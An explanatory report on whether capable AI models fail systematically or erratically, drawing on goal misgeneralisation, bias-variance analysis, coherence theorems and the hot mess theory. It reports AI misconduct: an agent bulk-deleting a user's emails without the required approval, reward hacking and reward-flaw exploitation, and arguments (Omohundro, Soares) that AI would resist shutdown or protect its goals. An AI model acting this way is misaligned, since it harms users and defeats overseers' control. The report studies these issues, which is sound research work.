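# Whether capable AI models reliably pursue the objectives they understand

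## Understanding an objective and acting on it

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month and told it to make a profit. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model called this "an excellent point" and then announced that it would eliminate discount codes. It was offering them again within days, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

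A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies now connect these models to tools such as web browsers and email accounts and let them work through long tasks on their own. A model working this way is called an agent. An agent can fail because it misunderstood the request, but in the shop example the model correctly described what it should do and then did something else. Researchers disagree about whether a capable model fails like this in the same way each time, as it would if training had given it some other aim, or in a different way each time. Testers have a fair chance of finding a recurring failure, while an erratic one may never show up in testing. But if a recurring failure reflects a wrong aim, a more capable model will do more damage pursuing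 it.

### Three objectives

The *intended objective* is what the developer or user wants the model to achieve, which in the shop was profit. The *training objective* is what training actually rewarded. The objective that the model's behaviour serves is whatever goal best fits what the model does.

A model can end up pursuing something other than the intended objective in two ways. First, the training objective may be a poor stand-in for the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it specification gaming. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, the training objective may be sound, but the model may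 learn a different one, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example. An agent was rewarded in training for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that always followed that order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot, skilfully avoiding obstacles, and kept collecting penalties even though it could observe them. Its behaviour fit the objective "follow the partner", which had been indistinguishable from the intended objective as long as the partner was an expert.

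Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, which served no objective. They distinguish this kind of failure from the pursuit of a goal by asking whether an observer can view the model as performing some task well. If so, its behaviour is consistent with that goal, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or has a "desire" for it. This report uses "objective" in the same sense. Attributing an objective is still uncertain because several goals may fit the same behaviour, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents.

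The shop offers some evidence about which objective its manager's behaviour served. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. For a second phase, the company introduced newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive, and the business improved. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80%, but that the chief executive agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Because leniency fell in one form and rose in others, it looks more like a standing tendency to please customers than a series of separate mistakes, though this is an interpretation of one business and not a measurement.

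### What counts as understanding, and what counts as pursuit

In this report, a model *understands* an objective if it can state the objective, judge actions against it and pick the right action when asked. For example, a model running a shop would understand its objective if it could state that its job is to make a profit, recognise that a given discount works against this, and choose the better of two prices when asked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether OpenAI's o3 could judge its own actions in this way. When the evaluators asked o3 whether a plan it had just produced fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

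Some readers will object to saying that a language model knows something, because philosophers usually define knowledge as justified true belief and it is hard to see in what sense a model believes anything. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (Broersen, 2025) grants this difficulty but still attributes knowledge to chatbots on the strength of their answers, much as people speak of a text containing knowledge. It then argues that chatbots do not base their behaviour on this knowledge, and that more data and more training will not change this because the core training technique does not establish the connection. One can accept Broersen's pragmatic notion of knowledge without accepting that conclusion, which rests on an argument about how models learn and not on an experiment.

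An agent can also lose an instruction it was given earlier. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, told an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. By her account, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent had lost the instruction when the software condensed the earlier part of the session to save space. When she confronted it, the agent replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue's message had just restated the instruction, so the reply shows only that the model could judge its past actions against a rule it had been given again, not that it had knowingly disobeyed.

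A fair test therefore has to establish what information the model had when it acted. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs each decision with factual questions about the same situation, which the model answers separately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses an agent's own reports and its internal activity to estimate what it has registered about its surroundings in a simple grid world, then compares this with its moves.

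*Pursuing* an objective is more demanding than understanding it: the model has to choose actions that further the objective across runs, across situations and over the whole length of a task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn part of this into a number. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

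goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

Here the random score is what an agent would get by acting at random, and the full-use score is what the model would get if it applied all its relevant skill. A value of 1 means that the model applied all of that skill, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. One task is to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, given a measuring tool with random error that the model can use any number of times. To find the full-use score, the researchers first have the model estimate the height of a block as its only task. They then simulate how tall a tower it would build if it estimated just as well during the building task. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measuring skill allows.

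Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they measured carefully when measuring was the whole task but took too few measurements when it was only the first step in building a tower.

### Capability and propensity

The tower-builders had the skill but did not fully use it. Other failures look similar but have a different cause. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes out a correct solution, even the correct algorithm, but cannot execute it correctly. Running the algorithm in an external program gets around the problem. The model here lacks the *capability* to carry out the steps, whereas *propensity* concerns how often a model does something it is able to do.

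*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks optimally but is biased about gender or age, so it assigns them poorly whenever those factors are present. Testing it only on cases without those factors would not reveal the bias.

They also point out a formal difference. More capability never hurts, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model has some preference for red over blue and must choose the pot with more money in it. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. With $200 in the blue pot, it fails only if the preference is strong. Each task thus has a band of acceptable propensity, from a lower limit *b*ₗ to an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and the researchers model the chance of success for a model with propensity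 θ as proportional to

σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and *a* sets how sharp the limits are. The first factor penalises too little of the tendency and the second too much. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor drops out and what remains is the standard curve for a capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models towards one extreme or the other, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone.

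In long tasks, it is harder to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is failing to use it. A model that sets the right price when asked directly, but the wrong one after three hundred messages with customers, may be failing to use the ability or may lack it under those conditions. The grid-world researchers note that their measurements separate having the information from acting consistently with it, but do not by themselves identify the cause of a failure.

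### Why the same model behaves differently from run to run

A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at a task. Two runs of the same model on the same task usually differ, and the most basic reason is random sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. That pick becomes part of the text the model continues, so once two runs differ by even a single word, the model is continuing two different texts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected and got a different response nearly every time.

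The wording of the prompt also strongly affected how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behaved in the four scenarios of *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*. Goal-directedness, however, changed only moderately when Everitt and colleagues tried to motivate the models they tested through the prompt.

An agent's next decision also depends on its past actions, the replies it received and any notes it kept, so two runs with identical instructions can reach the same decision point with different information. In Yue's case, the decisive event was the loss of one sentence from the record.

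A *systematic failure* recurs in the same form when the model repeats the task. An *inconsistent failure* takes different forms or occurs only in some runs. A model can have a stable propensity for an inconsistent failure. For example, it might delete the wrong file in three out of ten runs, month after month, without anyone being able to predict which runs will fail.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to separate the two kinds of failure when the answer is a number. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer lies from the target, and has nothing to do here with prejudice. *Variance* is how far single answers scatter around the model's own average, measured as the average squared distance. If error is the average squared distance from the target, then

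error = bias² + variance

Take a target of 10. One model answers 13 every time. Its average is 13, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its error is 9. Another model answers 7 or 13 with equal chance. Its average is exactly 10, so its bias is 0, but every answer lies 3 away from that average, and its variance is 9. The two models have the same error, which is all bias in one and all variance in the other. Most real cases are mixtures. A model that answers 11 or 13 with equal chance has an average of 12, a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, for an error of 5, one fifth of which comes from variance. (Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence.)

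The identity holds because the difference between an answer and the target equals the difference between the answer and the model's average plus the difference between that average and the target. Squaring this sum produces a cross-term, which averages to zero because the deviations above and below the model's average cancel.

Over many runs, the scattered model's answers average about 10 and the constant model's average 13. A single answer of 13 could have come from either model, and so could three in a row, which the scattered model produces one time in eight. Incidents call for the same caution. Yue's inbox was one run, so even a detailed account of it can't establish what the agent would have done on a second attempt. Hägele and colleagues therefore draw at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. To estimate variance, they keep one model fixed and vary the sampling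 and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt, whereas textbook treatments retrain the model several times.

Bias in this sense does not imply a wrong objective, since a model that always makes the same arithmetic mistake is biased too. Hägele and colleagues stress that the measure needs a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests, which many open-ended tasks lack. Where the measure applies, they divide bias into the distance between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and the distance between the training objective and the intended one.

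### Two expectations about capable models

Researchers hold two broad expectations about how capable models will fail. Some expect training to make models better at pursuing some objective, so that if it is not the intended one, their failures will be systematic. Such a model will understand what the user wants and competently bring about something else. Others expect more intelligent systems to behave less as if they served any single goal, so that their failures will be inconsistent and resemble industrial accidents. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed this "hot mess" theory in 2023. On both views, a model may act against an objective it understands, either because it has a competing objective or because its understanding is only loosely connected to its actions. The two views lead to different predictions about how the mix of bias and variance in models' errors changes as they become more capable.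 They also differ on long tasks, where a firm objective should keep a model on the same course, while accumulating variance should make separate runs diverge. Finally, if a competing objective causes the violations a model commits while able to recognise them as violations, those violations should keep serving the same end; otherwise they should show no such pattern.

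## The case that capable systems fail systematically

The view that capable models will fail systematically has two versions. In the first, training leaves a model with a goal of its own, and the model pursues that goal even when it conflicts with the intended objective. In the second, the model learns what training rewarded, but the developers rewarded the wrong thing.

### Preferences that run in a circle

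The first version of this case came from arguments about the traits any capable decision-maker must have. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving AI systems of any design would tend to express their goals as utility functions unless their designers counteracted the tendency. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents its desirability to the system.

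The argument starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagined a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The diner then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. Nothing in these preferences prevents the cycle from repeating, with another penny lost each time.

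No utility function fits this diner, because it would need

*u*(onion) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushroom) > *u*(onion)

which makes *u*(onion) greater than itself. Any consistent ranking avoids the loss. There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

The diner violates transitivity, one of four conditions (axioms) in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

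- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B for sure, and some other gamble between them is worse.

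According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. If money stands in for utility, a fair coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so the agent need not contain these numbers.

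The coherence argument combines this theorem with the pizza example. If every violation of an axiom exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, and highly capable agents avoid guaranteed losses, then highly capable agents will act as if they were maximising the expected utility of something. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk based on his paper, Omohundro gave a further reason to expect AI systems to come closer to this than animals or companies do. Competition pushes animals and companies to fix only the weaknesses their competitors have found, whereas a system that can inspect and modify itself could look for all of its weaknesses. He also expected such a system to protect its utility function, because a later version with different goals would work against its present ones. He expected it to resist being switched off too, since a chess robot, for example, can't win games while it is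 off.

If that goal differed from the intended objective, nearly all of the system's error would be bias. ("Coherence" in this literature means that an agent's preferences fit together. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is a different quantity, and a model could in principle score high on one without scoring low on the other.)

### What the theorems leave open

Philosophers have challenged almost every step of this argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not refer to losses or exploitation. Drawing a conclusion about capable agents from the theorem requires a separate argument that violating each axiom leads to losses, and Thornley thinks this argument fails for the completeness axiom.

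Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may prefer neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal pots of money would make it prefer that pot. But the extra dollar may make no difference, in which case the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. A trader could try to exploit the gap by swapping the agent's egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, but after both it would have something worse than it started with.

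An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, for example, it refuses the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that this policy prevents all exploitation of incomplete preferences, and that an agent that can foresee the trades on offer never has to act against a preference to follow it. Such an agent avoids the losses without being an expected-utility maximiser. The policy doesn't help the pizza diner, whose preferences are circular, and Thornley accepts that such preferences leave an agent open to exploitation.

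The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book defending such exploitation arguments, replied that the agent has no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar when offered it, since the full egg is no longer available. Thornley answered that this concerns what rationality requires, while the AI argument concerns what advanced systems will do, and they might well follow the policy. Another reader asked whether an agent following it would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley said roughly yes, but only after the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen. Until then, its choices across a gap could go either way from run to run, and an observer would record them as variance.

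Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a similar gap in the argument for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, 0.01% or smaller. The agent is not guaranteed to lose by doing this, though it may look foolish.

Bales also raises an objection that would apply even if all four axioms held. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another penny to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It seems to be going in circles, but we can also describe it as wanting a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got exactly what it wanted. We can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility if we have enough freedom in choosing the utility function, so we can't predict anything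 from that description alone. We need some independent reason to expect utility functions of a certain kind, such as simple ones.

Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that efforts to make systems competent will push them towards acting like expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where others might exploit them. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this. He noted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but that people might be unable to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a very powerful system.

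That claim is plausible, but the case for systematic failure also needs a reason to think that a capable system's goal will be wrong. The coherence arguments don't give such a reason, because consistent preferences can be good or bad. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes training models to satisfy axioms like these, warns that a model could end up with a well-defined utility function that is "terrible", so other training signals remain essential.

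### Why the goal might be the wrong one

Soares (2022) claims in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects that an AI system will at some point become very good at things far removed from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour it showed in training will not carry over to those areas.

His explanation is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. He compares good capabilities to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. The goal a system uses these capabilities for is a "free parameter", and no comparable force pulls it towards what the developers want. Failures will correct a system that reasons badly about physics, but they may not correct an unintended goal, because the system may reason flawlessly about how to achieve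 it.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and hunger and sexual desire did this well. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproductive fitness, they did not adopt it as their reason for eating and having sex, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. In this report's terms, people understood the objective that had shaped them but kept pursuing other things.

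Soares also imagines a company that trains its AI to accept being switched off in a range of video games, to answer moral questions correctly, and not to underestimate the likelihood of bad situations. The company concludes that alignment was easy. When the system's abilities then increase sharply, the training to accept shutdown stops working, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, but the training against underestimating bad situations still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. Soares therefore does not count good answers to moral questions as evidence that a system will behave well. They show understanding, which he expects to improve whatever happens to the system's goals.

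This makes Soares's claim hard to test in advance, as he admits. He says people have already seen most of the early evidence he expects, so those who are unconvinced now will probably stay unconvinced until it is too late. The evolution analogy is also a single case, and developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee a problem and change their methods. Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance. Others argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities, the reverse of his view. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* sets out both positions and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them.

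Even if Soares is right, such a system might not fail in the same direction each time. David Johnston gave an argument that it would in 2026, during the debate that followed Hägele and colleagues' paper. Suppose a system is very good at working out how to achieve things, but training has left it with the wrong objective. It can work out the best available action for that objective and has no reason to act at random unless doing so is at least as good, so its failures will be consistent.

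Johnston then considered a system that picks an objective at random and pursues it competently. He thought such a system would be unstable, because it must retain a lot of information about its objective to pursue it for long. If it loses track of what it did yesterday, it may pick a different objective today and behave erratically, even though it has the skills to act coherently. But if alignment generalises as well as capabilities do, errors in new situations could be random or could depend on irrelevant details. Johnston therefore saw the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors as evidence, though perhaps weak, about whether Soares's claim is true.

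The exception for random behaviour matters because even a perfect player can show a lot of variance. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy against a strong opponent is to choose at random. The instability argument also fits some systems better than others. A language model working on a task has its instructions and earlier steps in its context, which might be enough to keep it on one course for that run. If its next run starts without that record, it could settle on a different course and follow it just as steadily. The argument does not rule out such a model, which would be consistent within each run but not across runs.

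Johnston could cite one experimental precedent. In the early 2020s, researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents tended to run past it and continue to the right. They could still handle the obstacles, but the objective had not carried over, and they repeatedly failed in the same way.

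The CoinRun agents were small and had learned a single game. Like the sphere-visiting agent in section 1, they never encountered a training case in which the intended objective and the one they learned called for different behavior. A language model that acts against an objective it can state is failing in a different way, and CoinRun gives little indication of how often to expect that.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

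The second version of the case requires only the goal misspecification described in section 1, not that a model have a goal of its own. Omohundro's chess robot also illustrates this problem. The robot keeps a count in memory of the games it has won. If its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. It could do this even if it understood chess, and what its designers hoped for, as well as anyone.

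The two-part split of bias that Hägele and colleagues use, mentioned in section 1, captures this:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

The second part stays the same however good the model becomes.

Suppose the ideal answer to a question is 10, but a flaw in the scoring means that training gives the most reward for 12. A weak model's answers average 13, with a variance of 9. Its bias is 3, of which 2 comes from the scoring flaw and 1 from missing the rewarded answer. Its mean squared error is 3² + 9 = 18, half of it from variance. A much stronger model answers 12 every time, so it has no variance and only the bias of 2 from the scoring flaw. Its error is 2² = 4, more than three quarters lower, but all of it is systematic, and further training on the same reward will not remove it.

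The two parts of bias can also cancel each other out. Suppose another weak model averages 9, with a variance of 1. Its average is 3 below the answer that training rewards, 12, but that answer is 2 above the ideal, 10. The model's average is therefore only 1 below the ideal, and its total error is 2 (a squared bias of 1 plus the variance of 1). If the model gets better at what training rewards until it always answers 12, its total error rises to 4, which is worse for the developers.

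These figures are invented, but Hägele and colleagues share the underlying worry. They write that if the training objective is poorly specified, the gap between it and the intended objective could dominate the error as other sources of error shrink towards zero. They believe the tasks in their experiments, such as multiple-choice questions and coding problems with tests, had no serious flaw of this kind. Their results therefore provide little evidence about this version of the case, although Hägele and colleagues lean overall towards expecting inconsistent failures.

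The split also separates the two versions of the case. The CoinRun agents missed the coin, which training had rewarded, so their error falls in the first part of the bias. A robot that inflates its own count of wins does what its reward favours, so its error falls in the second part. The remedies also differ. Developers who find a flawed reward can correct it and train again, but even an accurate reward would not have helped in CoinRun as long as every training level had its coin on the right.

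This second version seems better supported than the first. It doesn't depend on sudden leaps in ability, and developers have repeatedly caught models exploiting flaws in their rewards, including in 2025 and 2026. It does depend on the flaw being stable and the model finding it reliably. If a model finds a loophole in only one run out of twenty, its failures will look inconsistent, even though each one earns the same undeserved reward. The model's actions may also vary from run to run if there are many ways to pass a flawed test, even when they all serve the same purpose.

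### Selection for competence

Neither version yet explains why systems that people find useful should be consistent in the first place. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, gave a short answer in 2023. He was responding to Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory and the survey that came with it. Kokotajlo suggested defining a system's general competence as

competence = intelligence × coherence

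and then rereading the classic arguments about AI risk with "competence" in place of "intelligence". He thought they would survive the change. Developers and customers want systems that get things done, so they select for the product of the two factors. A brilliant but scattered system would have trouble seizing power, but it would also have trouble competing in the market, and perhaps even in training.

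Competence here is intelligence multiplied by coherence. For example, a system with an intelligence of 10 and a coherence of 0.4 has a competence of 4, while one with an intelligence of 8 and a coherence of 0.7 has a competence of 5.6, so buyers will choose the less intelligent system. But a third system with an intelligence of 20 and a coherence of only 0.3 has a competence of 6, which beats both. Selecting for competence rules out extremely incoherent systems, but it does not guarantee that coherence will rise, because enough intelligence can make up for low coherence.

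Companies try to reduce their models' total error, which should shrink both bias and variance but doesn't directly target the ratio between them. Even if the market rewards reliable systems, their rare failures could still be erratic.

Success also doesn't seem to require a single stable set of preferences. Bales gives the example of a company board whose three members decide by majority vote. Alice ranks the options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board therefore prefers X to Y (Alice and Carol), Y to Z (Alice and Bob), and Z to X (Bob and Carol), so its preferences run in a circle, as the pizza diner's did. Companies with boards that vote this way nevertheless survive fierce competition. Bales suspects that exploitation of circular preferences is rarely a serious threat in practice, or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh it. Swindlers mostly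 rely on false information, which works just as well on someone with perfectly consistent preferences.

He adds that making a system fully consistent takes effort that its developers could spend on more useful improvements, such as a better understanding of financial markets. So competition may well favour systems that stay on task, as Kokotajlo argued, while leaving them with preferences that don't combine into a single goal.

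### How much consistency serious harm requires

Defenders of the case concede much of the theory when they reply that an AI system far more capable than people could overpower them even if its preferences were only about as consistent as theirs. Humans are inconsistent by almost any standard, yet they build roads and helicopters and have more influence over their surroundings than any other animal. Kokotajlo himself said he was planning for a world in which AI systems are roughly as much of a hot mess as humans, at least at first.

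If this is right, the disputes over completeness and continuity matter much less. A system could have preferential gaps, change its mind about minor things, and abandon some projects, yet still do great damage by pursuing one bad aim for long enough.

The reply weakens the requirement for consistent aims but does not remove it. People achieve large things mostly by working together over long periods, which requires a shared aim. If a model's unintended aims differed from one run to the next, its copies would not share an aim, and no aim would last beyond a single run. The damage would then be limited to what one run could do, which might still be a lot if that run controlled something important. A flawed reward is harder to dismiss on these grounds because every copy of a model comes from the same training. If the model learned to exploit a flaw during that training, all its copies would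 have learned to do so.

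## The case that capable systems fail inconsistently

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed what he called the hot mess theory, that agents' behaviour usually becomes less coherent as they become more intelligent (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He defined coherence as how well an observer can explain an agent's behaviour as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. He started from intelligent things that already exist, whereas most arguments for systematic failure start from what a highly capable system would have to be like. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they sabotage their own plans and pursue goals that conflict and change.

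Sohl-Dickstein was responding to a familiar argument about AI risk, in which a superintelligent system pursues a slightly wrong goal so effectively that it causes a catastrophe. He thought this argument assumed that the system would also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or institution. He doubted that it would be, partly because of how language models behaved. When they did something unexpected, he wrote in March 2023, they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Their behaviour was poorly thought out and changed with small details of the prompt or the random sampling. The reward exploits that developers have caught since then fit this description less well.

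He also expected consistency to become harder to achieve as systems grew more complex, because acting only to pursue one goal is a very strong constraint on behaviour. Training a model to optimise something does not guarantee that it will satisfy this constraint. People use language models for tasks quite unlike the next-word prediction that the models first learned. Reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, often has no fixed objective, because training typically relies on outdated data and on several models that change together.

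### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to test the theory, but no accepted measure of intelligence or coherence covers both ants and companies, so he asked people to judge. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. One of them filled two of the 15 roles.

Four of them each drew up a list: well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and human institutions such as companies and governments. This produced 60 entities. Five subjects ranked all 60 by intelligence, with instructions to consider capability and to ignore how effectively the entity used it. Six others ranked the same 60 by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein phrased the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous:

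- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function"?
- How well does its behaviour align with "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"?
- To what degree is it "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Sohl-Dickstein asked the subjects to consider machine-learning models' behaviour on tasks after training. He did not tell them his hypothesis, gave each of them the entities in a random order, and had each rank the entities by only one of the two qualities. He then averaged the rankings.

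Within each category (living creatures, institutions and models), the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. Jakub Kraus's review of the essay, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), described the correlation as strong for creatures and models and moderate for institutions. At similar levels of judged intelligence, the subjects considered models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this, since extra intelligence persists only if it helps a creature survive and reproduce. He was cautious about comparing categories, however, as at least one subject had ranked every organisation as smarter than every individual person simply because organisations are made up of people.

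Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, with results that were suggestive rather than definitive. He, Hägele and other colleagues reported it again in a 2026 paper, alongside their experiments on language models.

### What the rankings measured

In a thread about the essay on the LessWrong forum, titled *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader suspected that the result for organisations came from how people choose examples. The organisations that come to mind are notable ones, and either intelligence or coherence can make an organisation notable.

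Suppose that half of all organisations are intelligent, half are coherent, and the two qualities are unrelated. If people list only organisations that have at least one of these qualities, every unintelligent organisation on the list will be coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones will be. The qualities will then have a correlation of −0.5 on the list, despite having none among organisations in general. The reader did not think this selection effect explained the result for animals and plants. It might also affect the results for models and people, because Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both.

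The same reader thought the subjects had confused coherence with simplicity when they judged animals and plants. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it needs water, but it still seems more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe. The AI researcher Lauro Langosco made a similar point about a ball rolling down a hill, which we can describe very well as minimising its potential energy. Sohl-Dickstein had considered a related possibility, that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but people understand fewer of the things crows do.

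More capable agents also have more ways to look inconsistent. Another reader compared a thermostat with a person who leaves a window open while the heating is on. The person seems muddled, but the thermostat doesn't, because it can't close the window.

The three phrasings of the coherence question also measure different things. A commenter in the 2026 debate pointed out that the first two suggest an agent that wants one specific thing, while the third is about whether parts of the agent work against each other. Someone who is good at several unrelated hobbies would score badly on the first two but well on the third. A bad score on the third would fit a person who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution. If the subjects mainly had the first two phrasings in mind, the survey shows little more than that intelligent agents pursue a wider range of goals.

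This ambiguity may explain why the subjects largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reported the disagreement and noted that the trend was still larger than the error bars on the averages. But those error bars measure only how precisely he estimated the average ranking, not whether the six subjects were ranking the same quality.

Sohl-Dickstein also proposed ways to replace opinions with measurements. For a model, researchers could check how much its performance changes when they slightly alter the task or the random seed used in training. For an organism or institution, they could estimate the share of a scarce resource, such as food or money, that goes to activities unrelated to the organism's survival and reproduction or the institution's mission. These estimates would still require judgement, such as deciding whether a charity's fundraising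 counts as part of its mission.

The survey is weak evidence about AI. It shows what a handful of researchers thought in 2023, and several of the models they ranked were image classifiers, for which it is hard to say what pursuing a goal would mean. The 2026 paper's main evidence is instead a measurement of how much of a model's error comes from variance.

### Language models as dynamical systems

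The theoretical case for inconsistent failure starts from the fact that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning it has a state and a rule for how that state changes. The state is the text so far, and the rule adds the next word or word fragment. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps reliably reduce some fixed quantity, called a loss.

Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model before reinforcement learning is a dynamical system but not an optimiser. Developers have to train it both to act like an optimiser and to do what people intend, and nobody knows which of these properties will be more robust. The model will tend to fail inconsistently if optimising is the weaker property, and will competently pursue the wrong thing if doing what people intend is weaker.

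They then argue that optimisers are extremely rare. In mathematical terms, the systems that optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A simple example shows what this means. Suppose a system has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, which change at the rates

*ax* + *by* and *cx* + *dy*

Such a system always moves straight down the slope of some landscape only if *b* equals *c*. If we choose all four numbers at random from a continuous range, the probability that *b* and *c* are equal is zero. With ten coordinates, 45 such pairs have to match, and with a thousand, nearly half a million do. More generally, Hägele and colleagues write in the blog post about their paper that the number of constraints required for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They expect the difficulty to increase as models become more capable, because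 the range of possible states and actions expands.

A system can be effective without being an exact optimiser, even if exact optimisers are rare. If the landscape in the example is a bowl and *b* differs slightly from *c*, the system still reaches the bottom, but along a curved path. The case for systematic failure requires a system that gets most of the way to its goal, and the measure-zero argument does not show that such systems are rare.

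The other part of the theoretical case is that random errors accumulate. If an agent drifts one unit to the left or right at random with each step, its average position doesn't change, but the variance of its position after *n* steps is *n*. If the agent halves its accumulated drift before every step, the variance never exceeds 4/3. Such correction is therefore very powerful, but Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the real world are often irreversible. For example, an agent that has deleted a file cannot average that action with a better one.

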